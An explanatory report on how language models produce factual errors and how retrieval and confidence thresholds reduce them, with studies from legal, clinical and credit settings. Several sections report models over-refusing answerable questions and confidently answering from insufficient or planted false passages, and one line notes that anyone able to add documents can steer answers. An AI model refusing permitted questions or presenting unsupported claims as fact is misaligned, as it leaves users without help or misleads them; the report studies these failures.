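# Retrieval and confidence thresholds as controls on factual error in language models, and the error that remains in credit, clinical and legal use

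## How language models get facts wrong, and the two controls

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots use this loop, as do tools that answer lawyers' research questions, summarise patient records and draft letters for banks. No step in the loop checks whether the finished sentence is true, so the output can be fluent but false. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

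Organisations that use language models rely mostly on two controls to reduce factual error. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. With a confidence threshold, the system scores each answer and either withholds those that score too low or sends them to a person. Both controls usually lower the rate of false statements, but neither eliminates them.

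### Why continuing text produces falsehoods

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until its probabilities match those in the text. Some of the model's false statements come directly from this text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model learns the errors in its training data along with the knowledge, and that the data stop at a fixed cutoff date.

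Cleaner training text would reduce factual errors but not eliminate them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none. A model that has learned what birthday sentences look like will spread its probability over plausible dates, 364 of which are wrong for any given person.

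Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. After this first stage of training, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true. The argument uses Alan Turing's method of estimating the probability that the next item will be new from the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. Models seldom get recurring facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. The bound holds in a simplified setting, for arbitrary facts and for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. It would not apply to a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know". Later training removes many errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy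 incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

### Four kinds of factual error

The birthday is an *invented fact* because no document contains it. Some models invent facts far more often than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up names of bacterial species, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of the replies still assigned the species a category, and the rate for single models ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

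*Outdated facts* are claims that used to be true. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, that gave the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The case that the tool cited was real and still valid, but it described *Casey* as it was before 2022.

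Models sometimes misreport sources that are real and current. When Magesh and colleagues used Westlaw's research assistant, one answer described the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* as treating a lender's receipt of collateral as a return of part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. Checking only that the case exists would not catch this error.

The last kind of error is a *wrong inference from true facts*. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a document states that Bob's mother was born in New York, and someone concludes that Bob was born there too. The conclusion does not follow, even if every sentence in the document is true. It would follow if the document added that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

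These kinds of error overlap in practice, and other writers divide them differently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) cites a scheme of factual gaps, outdated knowledge and reasoning failures, then adds a separate category for values that a model makes up when the document it is given contains none. This report uses four kinds because the two controls affect them very differently.

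A second distinction, between correct and supported answers, applies to all of them. An answer is *correct* if it is true, and *supported* if the passage it cites or draws on backs it up. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which is both correct and supported when it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is still correct but *misgrounded*, their word for citing a source that does not support the claim or does not apply. An answer can also be supported but incorrect, when a model faithfully repeats a passage that is false or out of date.

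The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the input. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. Someone who counted only citations to nonexistent cases would get a much lower rate from the same answers, so a hallucination rate means very little without its definition. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, cites differing definitions as one reason for not pooling the sources' numbers.

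### Retrieval, step by step

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and describes a system simple enough to follow from end to end.

They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and split every article into passages of 100 words, which produced 21 million passages. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that the passage's vector would be close to those of questions it could answer. These vectors are computed once, in advance, and stored as the index. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever, the search component, then ranks passages by inner product, which it calculates by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A larger sum means a closer match.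 The system joins each of the top five or ten passages to the text of the question, and the language model writes an answer from the combination.

Retrieval ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so a highly ranked passage can be false, or can describe a ruling that is no longer in force or does not apply in the relevant state.

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole thing as one probability. With *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *z* for a passage,

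$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

where the sum runs over the top passages. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the model produces the answer when it reads that passage. Suppose the question is when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, and the retriever returns two passages with weights 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives "1954" a probability of 0.9 from the first passage and 0.2 from the second, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together on this quantity, without telling the system which passage was the right one.

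On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a far bigger model that answered from memory. In a separate writing task, human evaluators compared 452 pairs of outputs. They judged the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the same kind of model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index, the main remedy for outdated facts, updates what the system can answer without retraining. On questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% right, so an answer can be correct without being supported by the passages.

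Few current systems use the 2020 formula. Most use a general chat model without joint training and put the retrieved text in the prompt with the question. The model processes all the passages together, so there is no sum over passages and no explicit weight on each one. The prompts are also longer. Joren and colleagues used up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text, several times the length of ten 100-word passages. The search may use keywords, vectors or both, and many systems filter or re-rank the results before passing them to the model.

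Some systems search repeatedly, using the results of one search to write the next query. For example, to answer where Bob was born, a model might first find that his mother is Alice, then search for Alice's children and find a passage that gives his birthplace as New York. A single search on the original question might have missed that second passage. However, an early mistake, such as picking the wrong Alice, affects every later step.

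As a last step, most commercial tools have the model cite its sources. Typically, the prompt labels each passage and instructs the model to attach the labels to its claims. The model generates these labels the same way it generates the rest of the text, so a cited passage may not support the claim, and a reader has to open it to check.

In principle, retrieval should help most with invented facts, because the model can copy from the retrieved documents, and with outdated facts, if someone keeps the document collection current. It helps much less with wrong inference. It may also increase misreporting, because the model can misstate what the retrieved documents say.

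### The threshold

The second control, the confidence threshold, is much older than language models. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, and a classifier with a *reject option* may also decline to choose. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) then described the best possible rejection rule and its tradeoff between errors and rejections.

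The rule is to choose the most probable answer and withhold it if its probability falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative harm of wrong and withheld answers. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a withheld answer a penalty of λ, and a correct answer no penalty. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so answering is better when 1 − *p* < λ, or *p* > 1 − λ. If a wrong answer does ten times the harm of a withheld one, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

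All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. When they contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed for ordinary classifiers. The assumption is harder to meet with language models because their answers are free text. The system has to construct a *confidence score*, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct, from indirect signs such as token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers.

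*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two situations in which a model should decline to answer. Ambiguity arises when the inputs do not determine the answer, or when the model cannot capture the relation between inputs and answer. Novelty arises when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A score derived from the model's own output may detect ambiguity, but it is less reliable for novelty because a model can be wrong and still score high on inputs far from its training data.

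Two quantities describe the effect of a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, plot selective risk against coverage, and changing the threshold moves the system along this risk–coverage curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, apply both definitions to language models and show why neither number is enough on its own. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first gives wrong answers to 0.05% and the second to 8%, so the first looks far safer. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was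 most confident about.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, and *false abstention* is declining when a correct answer was available. A model can easily lower its error rate by abstaining more, and some apparent caution is only more frequent abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested whether models decline questions about concepts that do not exist. The three that declined most often (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, all small models) also tended to decline more questions about concepts that do exist.

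Developers can also train a model to abstain on its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that this fixes the coverage once training ends, whereas an operator can still adjust a threshold outside the model.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a hospital, bank or law firm asks a model 1,000 questions with known answers. The model gets 200 wrong on its own and 80 wrong with retrieval. A confidence threshold then withholds 150 answers, of which 40 are wrong and 110 are correct.

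| System | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% |
| With retrieval | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 100% | 8.0% |
| With retrieval and threshold | 850 | 810 | 40 | 85% | 4.7% |

The drop from 200 to 80 is a net figure. Retrieval might have corrected 140 answers and made 20 others wrong that the model had answered correctly from memory, and an overall error rate doesn't show those 20 separately.

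The threshold halves the number of wrong answers, from 80 to 40, but the error rate falls by less than half because the system also gives fewer answers. Withholding 150 answers at random would have removed about 12 wrong ones and left the error rate at 8%, so a score that removes 40 is informative, though far from perfect. A perfect confidence score would have withheld only the 80 wrong answers, for a coverage of 92% and no errors. This one also withholds 110 correct answers, 12% of all the correct answers the system had, and people now have to answer those questions themselves or leave them unanswered.

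The 40 wrong answers that remain all scored above the threshold. On the page they look the same as the 810 correct ones.

An error rate of 4.7% would be tolerable for casual questions, but it matters more in legal work because a document rests on many statements. If a brief takes 20 propositions from such a system, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 62%. Magesh and colleagues cite a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In a clinic, a single wrong answer about a dose or an allergy can do harm if the doctor acts on it before anyone checks. In credit, even a low error rate can affect many people. A lender that sent 100,000 machine-drafted refusal letters a year, with a false reason in 4.7% of them, would misinform about 4,700 people about why they were turned down. Most of them would have no way to discover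 the error, and some would spend the next year trying to correct a problem that had not caused the refusal.

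## When the retrieved documents do not contain the answer

Retrieval often fails to supply the full answer. The collection may not contain it, the retriever may rank the right passage too low, or the retrieved passages may answer only part of the question. The model still receives several pages of text on roughly the right topic, and if it answers anyway, the reader sees a statement that seems to come from the documents.

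An overall error rate does not show how often the retrieved documents lack the answer, because it combines failures to find the right text with failures to use it. Joren and colleagues separated the two by first checking whether the retrieved text contained enough to answer the question, then examining what the model did with it.

### Sufficient context

A question has *sufficient context* if the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite answer. A plausible answer must exist given what the passages state, where "plausible" means of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the passage reads "Ali lives in Paris". This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took the train from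 Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Contradictory passages are also insufficient unless they include information that resolves the contradiction.

A system can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it can check for sufficient context while running. For the same reason, the passages do not have to be true. A document that wrongly places Ali in Belgium is still sufficient context for the question.

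Joren and colleagues used a language model to label well over a thousand questions because labelling them by hand would have been slow. To test the model, they labelled 115 deliberately hard cases themselves, with passages that often mention the person or thing in the question without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with their labels in 93% of cases. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A cruder check, whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the text, agreed in 81% of cases, but it can't be used on live questions because they don't have a reference answer yet.

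They then applied the rater to questions from three datasets. The 452 from FreshQA are about facts that change over time and come with hand-picked web pages to support the answers. The 500 from Musique require chaining two to four facts, and the 500 from HotPotQA cover Wikipedia topics, with many also needing more than one fact. The rater found sufficient context for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only about 45% of those from Musique and HotPotQA. Musique comes with its own passages, so even a purpose-built test set can lack sufficient context for most of its questions.

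Finally, an *automated judge* (a language model that grades another model's answers) compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, abstained or wrong. Joren and colleagues call the wrong answers hallucinations, so their count includes answers that faithfully repeat a false passage and excludes answers that are correct but unsupported.

### Retrieval makes models abstain less

Adding retrieved text raised the share of correct answers, but it also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where abstaining was reasonable because the answers depend on the date.

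Retrieval is meant to reduce abstention somewhat, since a model that has received the answer should give it. The reduction is harmful only when the retrieved passages are insufficient to answer the question. The 115 hand-labelled cases are the clearest evidence of this because they do not depend on the automatic rater.

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
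| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Claude gave wrong answers to 2 of the 63 questions with sufficient context and 19 of the 52 without it, so most of its errors came from answering when it should have declined. GPT-4o's error rate was nearly the same in both groups.

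A perfect retriever would not have eliminated the errors either. Gemini got 9 of the 63 questions wrong even though the text it was given contained all the information it needed. Joren and colleagues examined such errors in the larger datasets. In some cases the passage and the reference answer disagreed, and in others the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. They could not determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

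### Why refusing on insufficient context costs too much

A system that refused whenever the rater found the context insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Across the three datasets, the larger models answered 35–62% of questions correctly without sufficient context.

Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In others, the passages contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question, for example, was which role an actress in a certain film played in a television comedy. The passages list the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model could recall from training. Sometimes the rater was mistaken, and often the model could have answered without any documents.

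On Musique, 55.4% of questions lacked sufficient context, and GPT-4o still got 61.4% of those right. Refusing all of them would lose about 34 correct answers per 100 questions asked, to prevent at most 21 wrong ones. The same policy looks much better on the hand-labelled cases, where GPT-4o got only 12 of the 52 right. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on the questions, and an organisation would have to measure it on its own questions.

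A correct answer may have only partial support in the retrieved documents, or none, and whether that is good enough also depends on what the answer is for. It may be enough for a quiz, but a lawyer who needs an authority to cite gains little from a true statement that none of the retrieved cases supports.

### A gate that combines confidence and sufficiency

Joren and colleagues instead used sufficiency as one of two signals. The first is the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right, obtained after it answers, either by asking for the estimate or by having the model grade its answers. The second is a smaller rater's label of the context as sufficient or insufficient. The rater processes the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any single chunk is, so it may miss cases where the necessary facts lie in different chunks.

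A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then combines the two signals into a score. Expressed as the chance that the answer is right, it has the form

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b c + d u)}}$$

where *c* is the self-rated confidence and *u* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. The weights *a*, *b* and *d* come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. The system applies its threshold to *s*.

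Suppose, with invented weights, that *a* = −2, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, and that the threshold is 0.6. An answer with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.75 if the context is sufficient, and the system releases it. The same answer scores 0.52 if the context is insufficient, and the system withholds it. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.70 even with insufficient context, so the system releases it. Insufficient context therefore raises the confidence an answer needs for release, but does not block every answer.

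The combined gate raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2–10 percentage points over a threshold on confidence alone, depending on the model, dataset and coverage. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA, the gain was over 5 points at around 70% coverage. There was no gain for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, which left the gate few correct answers to select, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

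Training the model to abstain worked worse. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On Musique, its abstentions then fell from 11.8% of questions to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Replacing answers only where the context was insufficient made little difference.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the models that developers use to score answers during training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 open models gave the higher score to the better-grounded of two answers, or to a refusal when the documents were insufficient. Before further training, the models did only slightly better than chance on a general test. Training on examples of grounded and ungrounded answers, some of them about criminal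 law in the Australian state of Victoria, improved results on a legal test by up to 25.6 points.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the sufficient-context study all date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones are much better at abstaining when the evidence is missing. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from memory. They asked each question with and without its supporting documents, and told the models to say so if they could not answer. On the versions without enough evidence, plus six with contradictory or cut-off documents, GPT-5 abstained correctly 90% of the time in Japanese and 93% in English. The rates were 95% and 97% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 80% and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

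Those rates are much higher than the 50–62% in the table above, but some of the improvement may come from differences in the questions and prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at abstaining, also declined 25.9% of the questions that it had the documents to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

Models have more trouble with subtler defects in the documents. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and edited the questions or their passages, for example by making two statements about a company's revenue disagree. The best model refused correctly in 73.0% of the single-document cases that called for refusal, and in 47.4% of those with several documents. These figures understate how often models refuse, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right defect from a list of six. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3%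 of the single-document cases that called for it, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

Search tools, which let a model decide when to retrieve, still reduce abstention somewhat. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. An unanswerable question might ask who won a World Cup that has not happened yet, or ask for the capital of "Georgia" without specifying the country or the US state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, and lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged about 53% without search and 50% with it, a much smaller fall than Claude's or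 Gemini's in 2024.

Correct abstention depended far more on the retrieved documents than on telling the models that they could abstain. When every document seemed to support some answer, the six models in this part of the study abstained correctly on fewer than 20% of the unanswerable questions. When every document indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained correctly on about 90% or more. Such documents are scarce because people seldom record that a question has no known answer. Telling the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention by about 10 points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

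Commercial products vary even more than the underlying models. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and their own employer, CustomGPT.ai. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of their 1,000 questions, and they asked each of those 18 three times. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 16.7% of the 54 attempts, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%. OpenAI's and Google's products had received the same instruction to decline. On the full set of questions, all three were right 97–98% of the time when they answered, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have missed the difference.

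Eighteen questions are too few to separate the two lowest rates, and the vendor had an interest in the result. An answer also counted as a violation even if it was true. Google's product gave 53 answers, of which 33 were correct, presumably because its model had learned the information in training. A model would not have learned a bank's internal policies or a hospital's own protocols that way.

### When retrieval causes too much abstention

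In other recent tests, retrieval had the opposite effect and made models abstain more often. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) asked models 199 questions about biology papers. With the top five search results in the prompt, Qwen3.8, a current open model, abstained on 49.8% of the questions, up from 4.0% with no documents, and its accuracy fell from 38.7% to 21.1%. An older Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 22.6% to 74.9%, and its accuracy also fell. The search results were abstracts, which often lacked the detail in question, and the models declined questions they would otherwise have tried to answer from memory.

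A strict instruction can have the same effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model instructed to answer only from its context abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the same kind of question correctly. The model gave far fewer correct answers under the strict instruction, though an operator who wants only supported answers would count the abstentions as a success.

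Fischer and colleagues got much better results by letting the model search repeatedly and read whole papers before answering. With web access, Qwen3.8 reached 87.4% accuracy and abstained on 7.5% of questions. To test the model without the answer available, they turned off web access and removed the source papers for 50 questions. Of the 27 questions Qwen3.8 had answered correctly with the papers present, it declined 24, got 2 right and got 1 wrong. Two other models declined 80% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly before. The samples are small, but they suggest that a system that searches repeatedly and reads whole papers can answer more questions and still decline when the source is missing.

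### Passages that almost answer the question

It is fairly easy to notice that a source is missing altogether, but harder to handle a passage that gives only part of the answer. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied passages that are accurate but too general. For instance, a model asked which disease lovastatin treats might receive a passage that mentions hyperlipidemia (raised blood fats) when the question calls for a specific inherited form. The definition of sufficient context puts this passage in the same category as one that never mentions a disease, but models respond to the two differently.

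Rayeed and colleagues wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" as one option. In their main comparison, Qwen2.5 7B chose that option for 83.8% of questions when the passage named no relevant disease, but for only 55.3% when it named the broader disease family. Its wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 18.1%. The two groups contain different questions, which explains some of the gap. To account for this, they compared each question with the same question asked without a passage. They attribute a 13.8-point drop in abstention to the family name, averaged over three small models. About half of the extra answers were wrong.

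The researchers confirmed the cause by editing passages that contained the answer. When they replaced the exact disease with its family name, the model abstained 17.4 points less often than when they deleted the sentences that mentioned it. A vague clue therefore made the model more likely to answer than no clue. The problem persisted when they filtered by confidence, used a 14-billion-parameter model, or told the model to abstain when it saw only a broad category.

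The better response would be to look up the diseases in the family. When the researchers supplied the correct family, a medical catalogue listed the right disease in 98.5% of such cases. Their best automatic system, which had to identify the family and then choose from the list, found the right disease in 26.8%.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains, even when the evidence stays the same. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier claim from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points for Gemma, Google's open model. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The second result is partly due to the scoring, which counted a reply that the model could not confirm the claim as an abstention. Even so, an abstention rate measured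 on single questions may not hold in a conversation.

### Misleading and conflicting passages

A retrieved passage can also state a definite answer that is false. Such a passage meets the definition of sufficient context, so a sufficiency check will let it through. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) showed, with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, that an instruction to abstain "if the context does not contain enough information" has the same weakness.

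Setiawan gave the models the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the missing-evidence version, none of the passages contained the answer. In the misleading version, Setiawan replaced the answer in one passage with a wrong name, date or number, and the other four passages gave no answer. One edited passage credited a song to Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn and still read naturally. Models should abstain in both versions, so the error measure is the share of questions they answer. An answer to a misleading version counts as an error even if it is correct, because the test measures whether the model detects that the passages are unreliable.

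When explicitly told to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the missing-evidence questions. They answered 41.6% of the misleading ones on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Without the instruction, the average was 58.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered the rate only to 37.8%.

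A system needs something to compare a passage with to catch that it is false. Setiawan had the model answer again without any documents and abstain if it was reasonably confident in a different answer. This cut the error rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded 49.8% of the correct answers the models gave with good passages, because the answers from memory were often wrong or worded differently. A variant used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It had an error rate of 14.0% and discarded 31.0% of those correct answers. Neither check helps when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage, and Setiawan offers both as diagnostic tests, not as fixes to deploy.

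Setiawan did not test large models, which may do better, and artificial edits may differ from the errors in real documents. But making a model larger does not by itself provide missing evidence. If the only passage about a firm's internal policy gives the wrong limit, nothing else in the prompt reveals the mistake, and the policy was probably not in the model's training data.

When retrieved passages conflict, the conflict is at least a sign that something is wrong. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the conflict in every contradictory case that Itai and colleagues gave it, although there were only three in each language. Many of the other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest.

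Retrievers rank passages by relevance, not truth, so anyone who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers, whether on purpose or by uploading an outdated draft. The organisation that runs the system has to decide who may add or change documents and record where each one came from.

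## Retrieval in clinical question answering

Retrieval suits medicine well because drug leaflets, treatment guidelines and hospital protocols set out in writing what a clinician should do, and an expert can check a model's answer against them line by line. In clinical tests, giving models these documents has often removed most of the errors they make when answering from memory. Some of the remaining errors occur because the search misses the right text, and others because no single passage answers the question.

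### Looking up the drug leaflet

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest successes, using a system that barely had to search. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, checked 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital for problems such as a wrong dose or a drug that did not fit the diagnosis. It checked each prescription once from memory and once with text from the official leaflet of every drug prescribed.

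Two senior pharmacists then looked for hallucinations, which the study defines as statements that contradict the leaflet or established clinical guidance. Without the leaflets, they found hallucinations in the output for 42 prescriptions (19.7%). With the leaflets they found them for 10 (4.7%), though a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.6% to 8.4%. Because the same prescriptions went through both versions, the results can be paired:

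| | Hallucination with leaflets | None with leaflets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination without leaflets | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| None without leaflets | 1 | 170 | 171 |
| Total | 10 | 203 | 213 |

The model still got ten prescriptions wrong when it had the leaflets. It had also got nine of these wrong without them, so the leaflets introduced a new error in only one prescription.

The retrieval method probably explains much of this. Each drug has a code in the hospital's records, and the system used the code to fetch the matching leaflet from a database of 583 entries. It did not rank passages by resemblance, so it could not pick a leaflet for a similar drug by mistake. If a code had no match, the system sent the prescription to a pharmacist, whereas an ordinary vector search returns the closest passages even when none is right. The database also covered every drug in the test.

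Of the original 42 hallucinations, 19 were wrong advice about doses, 7 were false statements about what a drug is for, and 16 were invented drug interactions. The leaflets cut interaction errors from 16 to 8 and all other errors from 26 to 2.

A model can copy a dose from one leaflet, but to check for an interaction it has to compare the leaflets for two drugs. A prescription with two drugs has one pair to check, and a prescription with four has six. A leaflet may also name a class of drugs instead of the one on the prescription. Most of the eight errors occurred in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model went beyond the leaflets when their information overlapped. They did not test this, and eight cases are few, but their explanation fits the general pattern that retrieval helps less with wrong inferences than with missing facts.

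None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study can show that the system raised false alarms about interactions, but not whether it would catch a real one. The pharmacists also marked only the problems that the model reported. They did not count false reasons for passing a prescription, so the true hallucination rate is probably somewhat higher than the reported rate.

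A leaflet also contains nothing about the individual patient. The system had no access to allergies, earlier medication or kidney function, so it could quote the leaflet's dose range correctly for someone who needed less. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that discussion of clinical AI should focus less on invented statements and more on omissions like these, especially failures to retrieve a patient's own data. Counting hallucinations misses these omissions, because every sentence in the answer may be true.

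### Searching a treatment guideline

Most clinical questions don't come with a code that identifies the right document, so the system has to search. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions about the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Their system split the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them by keyword and by vector, re-ranked the results and gave the model the top five. Five models answered each question with and without these passages.

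An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with reference answers from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if an answer contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or made up specific details.

| Model | Hallucinations without retrieval | With retrieval | Accuracy without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
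| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |

Across all five models, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose most for the three weaker models, while the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to distinguish from chance. With the guideline in the prompt, all five scored within 0.14 points of each other. The scale may partly explain this narrow gap, since a model that starts above 4 has little room to improve.

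Retrieval also shortened the answers, from an average of 484 words to 264. Shorter answers have less room for errors, and longer answers in this study contained more hallucinations. The reduction in hallucinations remained large after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

The search ranked the right passage in its top five for 92% of questions. To see what better retrieval could achieve, the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly. Its hallucination rate fell from 2% to zero and its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96. For this model, at least part of the remaining error came from the passages it received.

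The figure of 42% depends heavily on who marks the answers. In an earlier round, three surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without retrieval, compared with the judge's 36%. They found hallucinations in 7.3% of the answers from a commercial retrieval system built on GPT-5, a higher rate than for three of the four models that had no access to the guideline. On a second set of answers, the surgeons' overall rate was close to the judge's (16.5% against 18.2%), but their scores had shifted between rounds.

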